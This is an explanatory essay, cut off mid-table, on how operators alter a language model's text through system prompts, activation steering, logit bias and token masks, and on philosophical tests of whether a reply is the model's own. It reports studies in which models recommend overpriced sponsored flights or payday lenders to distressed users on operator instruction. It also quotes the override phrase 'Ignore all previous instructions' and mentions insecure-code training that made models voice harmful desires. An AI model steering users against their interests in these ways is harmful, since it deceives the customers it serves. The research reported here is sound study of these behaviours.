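# Prompts, activation steering, logit edits and token masks as degrees of operator authorship

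## Where an operator can change a language model's text

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, draws one, and repeats the process. Most people use such a model through a company's product, such as a shop's help window or a bank's app. That company can change what the model writes by giving it instructions, altering the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, raising or lowering the probability of particular words, or ruling words out.

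The *developer* trains the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes. The *operator* deploys the model and sets the conditions under which it answers. The *user* types the questions. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own GPT models. OpenAI and Microsoft often call the operator a "developer", so a "developer message" in their documentation comes from the operator.

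Suppose a customer who is about to buy a washing machine asks the assistant on a shop's website whether the extended warranty is worth buying. The model would begin its reply with "No" with probability 0.70, "Yes" with probability 0.20 and "Depends" with probability 0.10. (A real model also gives a little probability to thousands of other openings, which this example ignores.) The shop earns money on warranties, so it wants the reply to begin with "Yes".

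Those three probabilities are the *baseline*, which is what the same model would do in the same conversation without the intervention under discussion. The baseline still reflects the developer's training and any harmless instruction the shop has already given, such as a line telling the model that it works for an appliance store.

### From the question to the first word

Before the model processes any text, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each one with an ID number. In an example that OpenAI gives its customers, "time" with a space in front of it and "time" without one have separate IDs, and changing a letter's case can change how the tokenizer splits a word. An operator who wants to act on a word therefore has to find every token, or run of tokens, that can spell it.

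The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. At each position, a layer mixes in information from the vectors at earlier positions and then transforms the result. These intermediate vectors are called *activations*, and each one represents what the model has computed so far at one token position and one layer. In the lower layers, the activation at the end of the customer's question may encode little more than the question mark and its neighbours. In the higher layers, it carries information from the conversation that helps predict the next word, such as the washing machine, the warranty, and that somebody is asking for advice.

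After the last layer, the model uses the activation at the final position to compute one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so one more step, the *softmax*, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The following logits would produce the shop's baseline:

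| First token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.95 | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| Yes | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Depends | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three would leave every probability where it was.

The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called *sampling*. In a hundred such conversations, about seventy replies would open with "No". Operators can often adjust the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. OpenAI's API accepts values from 0 to 2, according to its *Create chat completion* reference. At a temperature of 2, the shop's three probabilities become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At a temperature near 0, the program draws "No" almost every time. No temperature makes "Yes" more likely than "No", so the shop needs another method.

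In the last step, the program appends the sampled token to the conversation and runs the model again to get the next one. A reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred such rounds. The first word can matter a lot because the model computes every later token from a text that includes it. If the first token is "Yes", the model will probably go on to give reasons for buying, because replies that open with "Yes" usually continue that way. But it could also write "Yes, but only if the machine is expensive to repair" or "Yes, a lot of people ask that".

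Many current models also write reasoning before the reply that the user sees. The same loop produces this reasoning token by token, so it may already include a conclusion about the warranty before the model starts the visible reply.

### Four places to act

Each of the four interventions enters this path at a different *place*, meaning a stage between the input and the emitted token.

The earliest place an operator can intervene is the input text. The shop can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the customer's question, with a line such as "When customers ask about the extended warranty, recommend it." The tokenizer splits this line into tokens like any other text, and it can affect every later activation. The shop has added to the model's input without altering the computation itself, and the model may follow the line, soften it or disregard it.

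In activation steering, the operator adds a chosen vector, the *steering vector*, to the model's activations at one or more layers while the model runs. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activations. The shop would want a vector that corresponds to something like recommending a purchase. It could look for one by comparing the model's activations on texts that recommend things with its activations on texts that don't. If the vector works as intended, it raises the logit of "Yes" without adding any words to the conversation.

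In a logit edit, the operator adds a finite number to the logit of one or more tokens after the model's layers have run. Adding 3 to the logit of "Yes" raises its probability from 0.20 to about 0.83. The edit applies only to the chosen tokens, so the model can still express the same meaning with others. In OpenAI's example, a sentence about making soup, an operator who lowers the logit of "pot" may get "saucepan". A shop that lowers the logit of "No" may likewise get "Not really". The edit also applies throughout the response. OpenAI advises using a smaller value if a favoured word starts to repeat, and a shop that adds a large number to the logit of "Yes" could have the same problem.

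A token mask is a rule that gives some tokens probability zero at a given step, whatever the model computed. If the shop permits only "Yes" as the first token, "Yes" is certain to appear, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.20. Masks are widely used to make models write valid data. When an operator supplies a schema (a formal description of the fields and values that an answer must have), the system works out after every token which tokens the schema allows next, and masks the others. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure for JSON, a common data format. The mask has to change as the model writes because, for example, an opening curly brace is valid at the start of the output but not halfway through the name of a field.

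The same announcement reports how much a token mask improved on training alone. OpenAI had trained its August 2024 model to follow complicated schemas, and the model did so 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark. With the mask, it did so 100% of the time.

The four interventions differ in how much of the model's computation comes after them. Every layer processes a system prompt, but only the layers after the point where the operator adds a steering vector process that vector. No layers follow a logit edit or a token mask, since only the softmax and sampling remain at that step. These differences apply to one token at a time, because every layer processes the sampled token as input at the next step, whichever intervention led to it.

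### Who can reach which place

An operator who runs an open-weights model on its own machines can intervene at all four places, as can the developer of a closed model. Other operators can make only the changes that the developer's interface accepts, which in late 2026 are mostly prompts and token masks.

Almost all providers let an operator write a system prompt, and nearly as many accept an output schema. OpenAI offers schemas on its models from GPT-4o onward, according to its *Structured Outputs* guide, and its *Using GPT-6* lists them among the features of the current family. Google's requests include a field for a response schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* covers Claude models from the small Haiku to the large Fable and Mythos, and describes how an operator can restrict a field to a fixed list of values or to a single value. The shop can therefore require a reply with a field for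 the warranty verdict and allow only the value "Yes" in that field.

The details of Anthropic's feature complicate the tidy picture of one intervention at one place:

- A schema also triggers an extra system prompt, which Anthropic adds automatically to explain the expected format. The operator who asks for a mask gets a prompt along with it.
- The mask covers the model's direct output but not its thinking. A Claude model could reason its way to the view that the warranty is a bad deal and then have "Yes" as the only value it can write.
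- A refusal on safety grounds takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI's version leaves room for refusals as well. This is unlikely to help the customer with the washing machine.

Logit edits are less widely available. OpenAI accepts a *logit bias* between −100 and 100 for each token and adds it to the logits before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 should make a token slightly more or less likely, while values near −100 or 100 should ban it or make it the only choice, so a strong logit edit is close to a mask. But OpenAI offers the setting only on "supported Chat Completions models", and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, lists logit bias among the parameters that reasoning models do not support. Microsoft's page covers models up to GPT-5.5, from April 2026. These reasoning models do accept developer messages, and almost all of them accept output schemas.

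The position on logit bias is less clear for the GPT-6 family. OpenAI tells operators to remove temperature, log probabilities and a related sampling setting from their requests whenever the model reasons, but does not mention logit bias. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so those three settings are never available on them. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirmed this for Astra on its release in September 2026. Log probabilities show how likely each emitted token was, so without them a shop cannot directly see the probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 that it is trying to change.

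Anthropic has made a similar change. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they set the temperature or either of two other sampling parameters. They can also fail if they use *prefill*, where the operator writes the opening words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. Prefill is input text, like a prompt, but it can have the same effect as a token mask. The model continues from "Yes" whether the operator prefills that word or masks all other opening words.

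Developers also seem to intervene at the sampling stage. In November 2026, Anthropic noted that text from three Claude models carries a watermark, and that on one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing when the operator changes the sampling parameters. This suggests that the system adds the watermark as it picks tokens. If so, the watermark is part of the baseline the developer provides, just as the training is.

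Activations are the least accessible. OpenAI's reference for chat requests lists dozens of parameters, and none of them takes a steering vector. (The GPT-6 family's "mid-turn steering" only lets a user send further instructions while the model is working, so it belongs with prompts.) An operator who wants to steer activations needs a model with open weights, or a hosting company that runs such a model and exposes its internals.

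### Place and size

Suppose four shops run the same model, and one changes its text with a prompt, one with activation steering, one with logit edits and one with a token mask. All four customers happen to get the same reply: "Yes, for a machine you use every day the warranty is worth having." One could argue that the reply from the shop using a prompt is the most the model's own. That model read an instruction and used all its layers to produce the recommendation, while the model with the token mask would have answered "No" if the mask hadn't blocked the word. On this view, the later the operator intervenes, the more of the answer generally belongs to the operator.

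The alternative view is that place is an implementation detail, and that what counts is how far the operator moved the model from its baseline. The two views can easily rank interventions differently, because an intervention at any of the places can be weak or strong. A system prompt that reads "Begin every reply with Yes" might raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.20 to nearly 1. A logit edit of 0.5 raises it only to about 0.29, so most of the shop's customers would still read "No". Ranking by place would still make the logit edit the deeper intrusion, even though its effect is much smaller.

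The point at which an operator acts may affect how much of the answer is the model's own, or only the size of the change may matter. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone, because they measure the size of a change but don't establish what would make an answer the model's own.

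## What it could mean for text to be the model's own

A minister who reads out a speech written by an aide did not choose the words, but may have planned to say much the same, may hold the views in it, and will probably stand by it when a reporter asks. Similarly, a language model's reply, such as "Yes, the warranty is worth having", can be the model's own in some senses but not others. Five tests each capture one of these senses.

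### Source, counterfactual and expression

A text passes the *source* test if the model's weights computed it. Almost everything a model emits passes, including nonsense. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that when somebody asks an AI assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can eventually degenerate into text that resembles the training data. If an operator's prompt sets this off, the resulting text passes only the source test. The model would not have written it without the prompt, the text reflects none of the model's traits, no weighing of reasons led to it, and the model would presumably disown it.

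A sentence that the shop's website pastes into the reply fails the source test. A word forced by a token mask is a borderline case, because the model's weights gave the word a probability but the operator removed the alternatives.

The *counterfactual* test is stricter. A text passes if the same model, in the same conversation, would have produced it without the intervention. Since the sampler draws at random, this is usually a matter of degree. After the shop adds 3 to the logit of "Yes", about 83 replies in 100 open with "Yes". About 20 of those would have done so anyway, so each of those openings has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing. The result also depends on whether the test requires the same wording or only the same gist, because hardly any long reply would recur word for word.

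Suppose the shop's prompt contains a true and relevant fact, that a third of these washing machines need an expensive repair in their fourth year. The model now recommends the warranty, though it would have advised against it without that fact. Its weights computed the reply, the advice is as candid as its other advice, different facts would have led to a different answer, and it would stand by what it wrote. The reply fails only the counterfactual test. That test seems too strict as a general account of ownership, since it would mean that an opinion isn't your own if you hold it because someone gave you a good reason.

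A reply can pass the counterfactual test even if the model could not have written something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's deliberation if necessary. Jones does it on his own, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. A shop could set up the same situation with a program that replaces any first word except "Yes". If the model draws "Yes" by itself, the reply passes the test, although no other opening could have reached the customer.

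A text passes the *expression* test if it reflects values or traits that the model shows across many contexts, so applying the test requires looking at the model's other conversations. For example, a shop might use a model without intervening at all. In 49 of 50 conversations the model gives measured advice about warranties, but in the fiftieth it happens to write "Yes, you'd be mad not to!" The model's weights computed this reply without interference, the process was open to reasons, and the model might well defend the reply if the customer questioned it. The reply fails only the expression test, because it is a fluke that doesn't reflect how the model usually gives advice.

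### Control

The *control* test comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that moral responsibility requires *guidance control*. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) defines the term this way: a person has guidance control of an action if and only if it issues from "the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism here is whatever process led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

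Moderate responsiveness has two parts:

- The mechanism must be regularly *receptive* to reasons, including some moral ones. There must be possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, and these situations must form an understandable pattern. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, somebody buys a concert ticket for $50. This person would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. If the same person would not see that $6 million is also too much, the pattern makes no sense and the condition fails.
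- The mechanism must be weakly *reactive*. In at least one possible situation, the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

Neither part requires that the person could have done otherwise in the actual situation. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls that stronger ability "regulative control" and argues that responsibility does not require it.

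Applying this to the shop means holding the intervention fixed and varying the conversation. The customer might add that the machine already has a free ten-year guarantee, or that they are emigrating in three months. If the advice changes, the process responded to a reason. The process should also be able to respond to reasons to refuse, for example when a prompt instructs the model to lie about what the warranty covers.

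Now suppose the shop masks every opening except "Yes", and a customer asks about an expensive and fragile espresso machine. The model would have given "Yes" a probability of 0.99 without the mask, so the reply is almost certainly what it would have written anyway. The reply is also in character, and the model would avow it. But the mask would have forced a "Yes" whatever the customer mentioned, so the opening fails only the control test.

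A model can be receptive to reasons without being able to react to them. This happens when a Claude model concludes "bad deal" but an output schema allows only "Yes". Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, describe a sailor who knows that the rudder is broken and so becomes "passive" about where the boat goes, and the model can fairly be described the same way.

Todd and Tognazzini think the original theory is too lenient. They imagine Tony, who can recognise anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. Because Tony can recognise and act on many other reasons, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, even though he could not see the reason that counted. A shop might want an assistant with a similar blind spot, one that is sensible about prices, delivery and fire safety but cannot recognise reasons against buying the warranty. The control test therefore needs a stricter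 condition, which Todd and Tognazzini consider as a repair to the theory. Under this condition, a text passes only if the process that produced it could have responded to the reasons actually present.

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's *own*. Fischer gives "own" a separate meaning here, so the requirement need not make a test of ownership circular. In his account, people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which involves coming to believe that their choices affect the world and that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment. It is contested whether language models believe anything like this, so the condition may exclude them altogether.

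But Fischer's account is also historical, and its treatment of manipulation is easier to apply to models. Fischer and Ravizza compare someone under significant direct manipulation to a marionette. Derk Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer is less concerned about an agent whom somebody designed at the start of its life. By analogy, the developer's training could leave a model with a mechanism of its own, while a vector that an operator adds mid-sentence could not, although training is also an intervention.

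### Endorsement

A text passes the *endorsement* test if the model affirms it when asked about it afterwards. Suppose the shop's website pastes "Yes, everyone should have one" into the model's reply, and the customer then asks, "Do you really think so?" The pasted sentence appears in the model's own turn of the conversation, and the model answers yes. The sentence fails the other four tests, so it counts as the model's own only by the endorsement test. Experiments would have to establish how often models accept planted words like this.

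The test also assumes that whatever answers the question is the same thing that wrote the text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts this, because one step of a model's computation seems to share little with the next beyond the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that models also pass much internal information forward from earlier tokens. At token 101, the open-weights model Llama 3 70B makes its prediction using 64,000 separate streams of 128 numbers each from the 100 earlier positions.

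This answers Birch well, but it helps less to explain endorsement. Beckmann and Butlin note that the streams persist whether the model is generating text or receiving it. A pasted sentence therefore leaves the same sort of trace as one the model wrote, and the model might base an avowal on either.

### Whose traits count

Suppose the shop's prompt tells the model to be Max, a cheerful salesman who thinks that people should insure everything they own. Max would say "Yes, absolutely!" The default assistant wouldn't, and the underlying network could produce that reply or countless others, depending on the prompt. So whether the reply expresses the model's values depends on whether "the model" means the network, the default assistant or Max. This is the *baseline problem*, and it affects the expression and endorsement tests most, because the first refers to somebody's values and the second to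 somebody's avowal.

If the standard is a character such as Max, an operator can make any text count as the model's own by inventing a character who would say it. The expression test rules out very little if the standard is the network, because the same network can write for both good and dishonest characters.

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask which entity would have a mind, if language models involve minds at all. Beckmann and Butlin consider the abstract model, the hardware that runs it, and the *virtual instance*, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation. They think the virtual instance is the strongest of these, and they add two persona-based candidates of their own. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which could continue even if the company switched to another model halfway through. On either conversation-based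 view, the prompt that created Max is arguably part of the speaker's history, so removing it to see what "the model" would have said may produce a different speaker.

The best case for calling the default assistant's text its own comes from the *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe, crediting others with the underlying idea. A network first learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, and so learns to simulate them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Lu and colleagues found a direction in some models' activations, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how close a model is to this character. On this account, the network is something like an author, and the Assistant is a character whose beliefs and values one can sensibly discuss.

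Some odd training results fit this picture. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can start expressing a desire to harm people. This broad change doesn't appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would write the code in each case. Somebody who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who does it on request is only following instructions.

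If a network writes a reply by inferring what the Assistant is like and continuing accordingly, "the model's own" most naturally means "the Assistant's own". It also follows that one planted word can affect the ownership of many others. For example, if a shop supplies "Yes" as the first word of a reply, the network infers that the Assistant is complying with the request, and that inference shapes the rest of the answer.

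Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and the alternatives they discuss would assign ownership differently:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only simulates and has no aims of its own, so any values in the text belong to the character.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Even a reply that no operator touched might then serve something other than the Assistant.
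- On the "router" view, a simple mechanism picks which character to play. Every sentence belongs to some character, but the choice of character belongs to none of them.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the character from the network. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the *user's* voice, about a coin toss that would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held up across many variants, while the network before its later training typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had shaped words that were supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which view is correct, since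 several of the views can explain it.

*On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda from the forum LessWrong, treats this as an empirical question with three possible answers. A model might have a lasting self that differs from the assistant character. It might have absorbed the assistant character so fully that the two are the same. Or it might have no consistent self, in which case the Assistant is merely the default persona and there is no special reason to treat it as the baseline.

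### Looking for shared preferences

If a network had values beneath all its characters, traces of them should turn up whichever character was speaking. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for shared preferences in two open-weights models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, from maths problems to harmful requests, showed the model two at a time, and recorded which one it chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a *utility* for each task, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. They then trained a linear probe, which is a simple formula that reads a prediction off the model's activations:

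$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation at the end of the task prompt, $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted utility, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers the researchers fitted on 4,000 of the tasks. On tasks not used for fitting, the probe's predictions correlated with the real utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

The researchers fitted this probe only to the default assistant, then tested it on other characters they created with prompts. Their set of seven characters included an evil one, whose utilities on Gemma had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's utilities at +0.24, whereas a probe that had learned only the Assistant's tastes should have scored about −0.15. In another test on Gemma, the probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points below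 harmless ones under the default assistant and 1.15 points above them under the evil character. The direction $w$ seems to represent something like "good, according to whoever is speaking".

The direction also affected Gemma's behaviour. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other, six prompted characters chose the favoured task about 95% of the time on average. In open-ended conversations, the same steering could make the evil character more evil.

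Gemma's characters share some machinery for preferring things, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences common to all of them. This is mild evidence against the shoggoth view. It also suggests that calling text the network's "own" means very little for the expression test, because the network may have a way of valuing things without having values.

The evidence for sharing between characters is limited. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. On Qwen, the researchers could not get steering to work the same way, and almost nothing carried over between the default assistant and a version that fine-tuning had made sadistic. The researchers suggest that Gemma may share more between characters because it is smaller.

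### Whether a model can author anything

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would reject any attempt to call text the model's own. When a customer reads "No", a different random draw could have given them "Yes", and nothing in the system was committed to either answer. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output unpredictable without giving it an author. Written reasoning doesn't give it one either, because it consists of more tokens from the same process. A system that generates several answers and picks the most common one has not recognised that answer as the best supported.

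Keshet holds that an author must be able to treat a claim as its own and answer for it. A model can assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Its words, like a thermometer's "22°C", have meaning only because people interpret them. If all this is right, a shop that turns "No" into "Yes" takes no authorship from the model, because the model had none, and only the people involved are answerable.

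Sampling matters less to this argument than the title implies. At a temperature near 0 the program would draw "No" almost every time, and Keshet would still deny that the model had chosen it. The argument depends on the premise that an author's states must mean something *to the author*. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, dispute that premise, and Keshet mostly replies by restating it.

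Most of the question about operators remains even if Keshet is right. If someone puts a thumb on a thermometer's bulb, the reading depends on the thumb as well as the room, and we can measure by how much without supposing that the thermometer means anything. Similarly, we can study how far a reply depends on dispositions the model shows across conversations and how far it depends on the operator. *On the functional self of LLMs* defines its subject as a persistent cluster of values, preferences, outlooks and behavioural tendencies, and explicitly makes no claim about consciousness. Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for a similar purpose. The source, counterfactual and expression tests need nothing stronger than these notions. The endorsement test is weakened most if Keshet is right, because an avowal without commitment is only more text.

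Keshet says that models fail Fischer and Ravizza's condition for control because statistical correlations govern what they write. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, disagrees, holding that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons, though full agency would need lasting memory and a stable personality. Developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel. No fixed rule covers such cases, so the model has to track the reasons in each one. Sekatskaya's argument is stronger on this point, because responsiveness, as Fischer and Ravizza define it, concerns what would happen if the reasons were different, and a process built from statistical correlations can be responsive in that sense.

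However, Sekatskaya relies on a weak standard, which a model can meet by responding properly in at least one alternative situation. Guidance control also requires an understandable pattern of responses, which models don't always show. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, opened its reply with "No", and then apologised and reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. No operator was involved, and the model resembles the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. Such a model could pass the control test on warranties and fail it on sums, so a verdict on one kind of reply doesn't carry over to another.

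## Prompts as instructions the model interprets

The shop's line in the system prompt, "When customers ask about the extended warranty, recommend it", stays there for the whole conversation, so it can affect the hundredth word of a reply as well as the first.

The effect of a prompt such as "If a customer asks about the warranty, recommend it" depends on the rest of the conversation. A customer who asks whether the warranty is worth having will probably get a recommendation. A customer who asks how to cancel a warranty has also "asked about" it, and the model has to infer whether the shop would want a sales pitch at that point. The model might interpret "recommend it" as permission to mention the warranty's strengths, or as an order to call it a good buy even for a $15 toaster. Adding 3 to the logit of "Yes" requires no such interpretation, because the change is the same for every customer.

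### What a prompt changes inside the model

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six open-weights models the same texts or images with different questions to see how prompts change activations. For example, a model read the same story after "What topic is this text about?" and after "What emotion does this text express?" The activations at the end of the input barely differed in the early layers, but the difference grew almost steadily with depth. In the upper layers, the emotion question made the activations for stories with the same emotion cluster together.

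The researchers then looked for the simplest formula that turns the activations under one question into the activations under the other. The simplest candidate adds the same vector $b$ to every activation $x$. A more flexible one, an affine map, also mixes the dimensions of the activation:

$$x \mapsto x + b \qquad\qquad x \mapsto b + (x - a)M$$

The plain shift explained the largest share of the change on texts and images not used for fitting. But a shift moves every story by the same amount, so it can't regroup them by emotion. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the regrouping. When the researchers put the converted activations into a model that had read the first question, its answers moved towards those it would have given to the second. More flexible formulas moved the answers further.

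Much of a prompt's effect is therefore a uniform shift, like the one a steering vector makes. The model may still be interpreting the prompt, since a person told to listen for emotion in a series of stories would also make one adjustment and keep it. But the prompts were short questions and the models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a long system prompt about how to treat customers.

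### The interpretation argument

Many people would say that a model that follows an instruction still writes its own reply, much as an employee who follows a manager's instruction still acts for herself. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A text is the model's own to the extent that the model's assessment of reasons settles it.
2. An instruction works only through that assessment, and the model can refuse it, qualify it or misread it.
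3. Activation steering, logit edits and token masks do not work through that assessment.

If all three are true, prompted text is more the model's own than text that an operator changed in one of the other ways.

"Assessment of reasons" can mean the process that the control test is used to detect, whose output would change if the reasons did. This process need not involve any inner experience. The first premise in effect makes the control test a complete account of ownership.

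The second premise is false of input text in general. A prompt that makes a model repeat "company" until its output degenerates doesn't give it a reason to write nonsense, nor does a prefilled "Yes" give it a reason to recommend warranties. The premise is more plausible if it covers only instructions, but whether it holds then depends on how models treat them.

### Rival instructions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English. When given only one instruction from a pair, eight open-weights models each followed it at least 94% of the time. The researchers then put one instruction in the system prompt and its rival in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 10% of the time, while other models followed it up to 96% of the time.

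Wording also mattered, though more for some models than others. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. Describing the configuration as locked in the system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with it by 27 percentage points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. An instruction's effect is clearly not fixed, but it is less clear that the models were weighing reasons, since some may just tend to side with the user.

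Balp-Straffon and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the input, before the reply began, to predict which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow. Their predictions were 97% accurate, counting both outcomes equally. A predictor given only the kind of conflict and the wording styles reached 80%. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that the decision can be read from the same model's activations by about the tenth layer.

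Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the logit of the reply's first word. If $C_A$ is the total contribution from the tokens of the system instruction and $C_B$ the total from the tokens of the user's, the system instruction's share is

$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}$$

The two shares add up to 1, but one can be negative, which means the instructions pushed the word in opposite directions. This happened in 26% of the conflicts between system and user instructions, and the system instruction won in only 11% of those cases. Zeng then put both instructions in the user's message and presented one as what most people do, for example by citing a survey of professionals. When the two pushed in opposite directions, the instruction presented as the majority's practice won 72% of the time. What most people do is some reason to follow an instruction, but a weak one when the instruction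 is to answer in fewer than five sentences.

Models often resolve conflicts between instructions without mentioning them. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models system prompts that assigned two opposed roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. When the researchers asked whether the two roles were compatible, 96% of responses raised the conflict. When they set an ordinary task instead, half of the answers did not mention it. Across the tasks, the models took one side in 45% of answers and refused in 2%. With the buyer and the seller, one-sided answers favoured the buyer by 34 percentage points.

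A shop can easily give the model conflicting instructions by telling it to put customers first and also to sell warranties. The shop has given no rule for choosing between them, so the choice comes from the model, and the customer sees only the resulting recommendation.

### Selling against the customer's interest

The experiments closest to the shop's situation involve booking flights. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants whose system prompt mentioned a sponsorship deal. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weights models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weights models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

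A short user request for a neutral comparison table cut these averages to 1% and 0%. This supports the second premise, because the models almost entirely stopped following the operator's hint when the user's request conflicted with it.

Another of Maier and colleagues' experiments suggests the opposite. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of a lender as promotion, which they estimate inflates the figures by less than 2%. Almost every reply followed the instruction, even though the user's distress was a very strong reason to disregard it.

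### Instructions to leave values out

An instruction can also specify which reasons the model should consider. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) wrote 100 requests for advice with a values concern in the background. Six models received each request with and without an instruction to leave such concerns out. In one request, the user has missed an important deadline and hurt the team, and the added instruction is to give a "strictly pragmatic answer focused on damage control and self-protection". These instructions came from the user, but an operator could put the same words in a system prompt.

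The six models also judged the answers without being told who had written them, and the most common verdict among the other five decided each case. The figures are counts out of 100:

| Model | Left values out, no instruction | Left values out, with instruction | Openly resisted the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 65 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 77 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 92 | 1 |
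| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4 | 96 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 82 | 0 |

Llama had the largest drop in cases where it rejected the framing of the request and argued from values, from 77 without the instruction to none with it. When Claude Opus 4.7 resisted, it usually gave the advice and objected to the instruction, while GPT-5 usually withheld the advice. The last column is more reliable than the one before it because the judges agreed closely on whether an answer resisted, but much less on whether a compliant answer had dropped values altogether or presented them as strategy ("honesty will protect your reputation").

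The models that complied may have judged the request correctly, since it is reasonable to want practical advice without a sermon. The same models could also refuse a worse instruction. Jalal-Kamali asked them to comfort a friend whose father had just died and to be "excessively cheerful and playful" about it. On 100 such items, Claude Opus 4.7 declined and offered an alternative 91 times, and Llama did so 12 times.

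DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning makes this defence harder to accept. In 83 of the 100 cases, the model mentioned the concern but set it aside as a constraint of the task. In the other 17 it didn't mention the concern, and it never objected in any of them. Written reasoning can omit things that influenced an answer, but here it suggests that the instruction had determined which reasons would count before the model weighed anything. This makes the model like Tony, who can respond to anyone's pain except yours. The word "only" in the second premise is then too strong, because the instruction changed the model's assessment as well as working through it.

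### Instructions to be someone else

A system prompt can have a deeper effect than training does. In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 tests that measure how a model takes on a character. It gives two scores from 0 to 1. *Depth* measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, including when someone asks it to stop, and *value drift* measures how far its answers shift towards harm. The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways:

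| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
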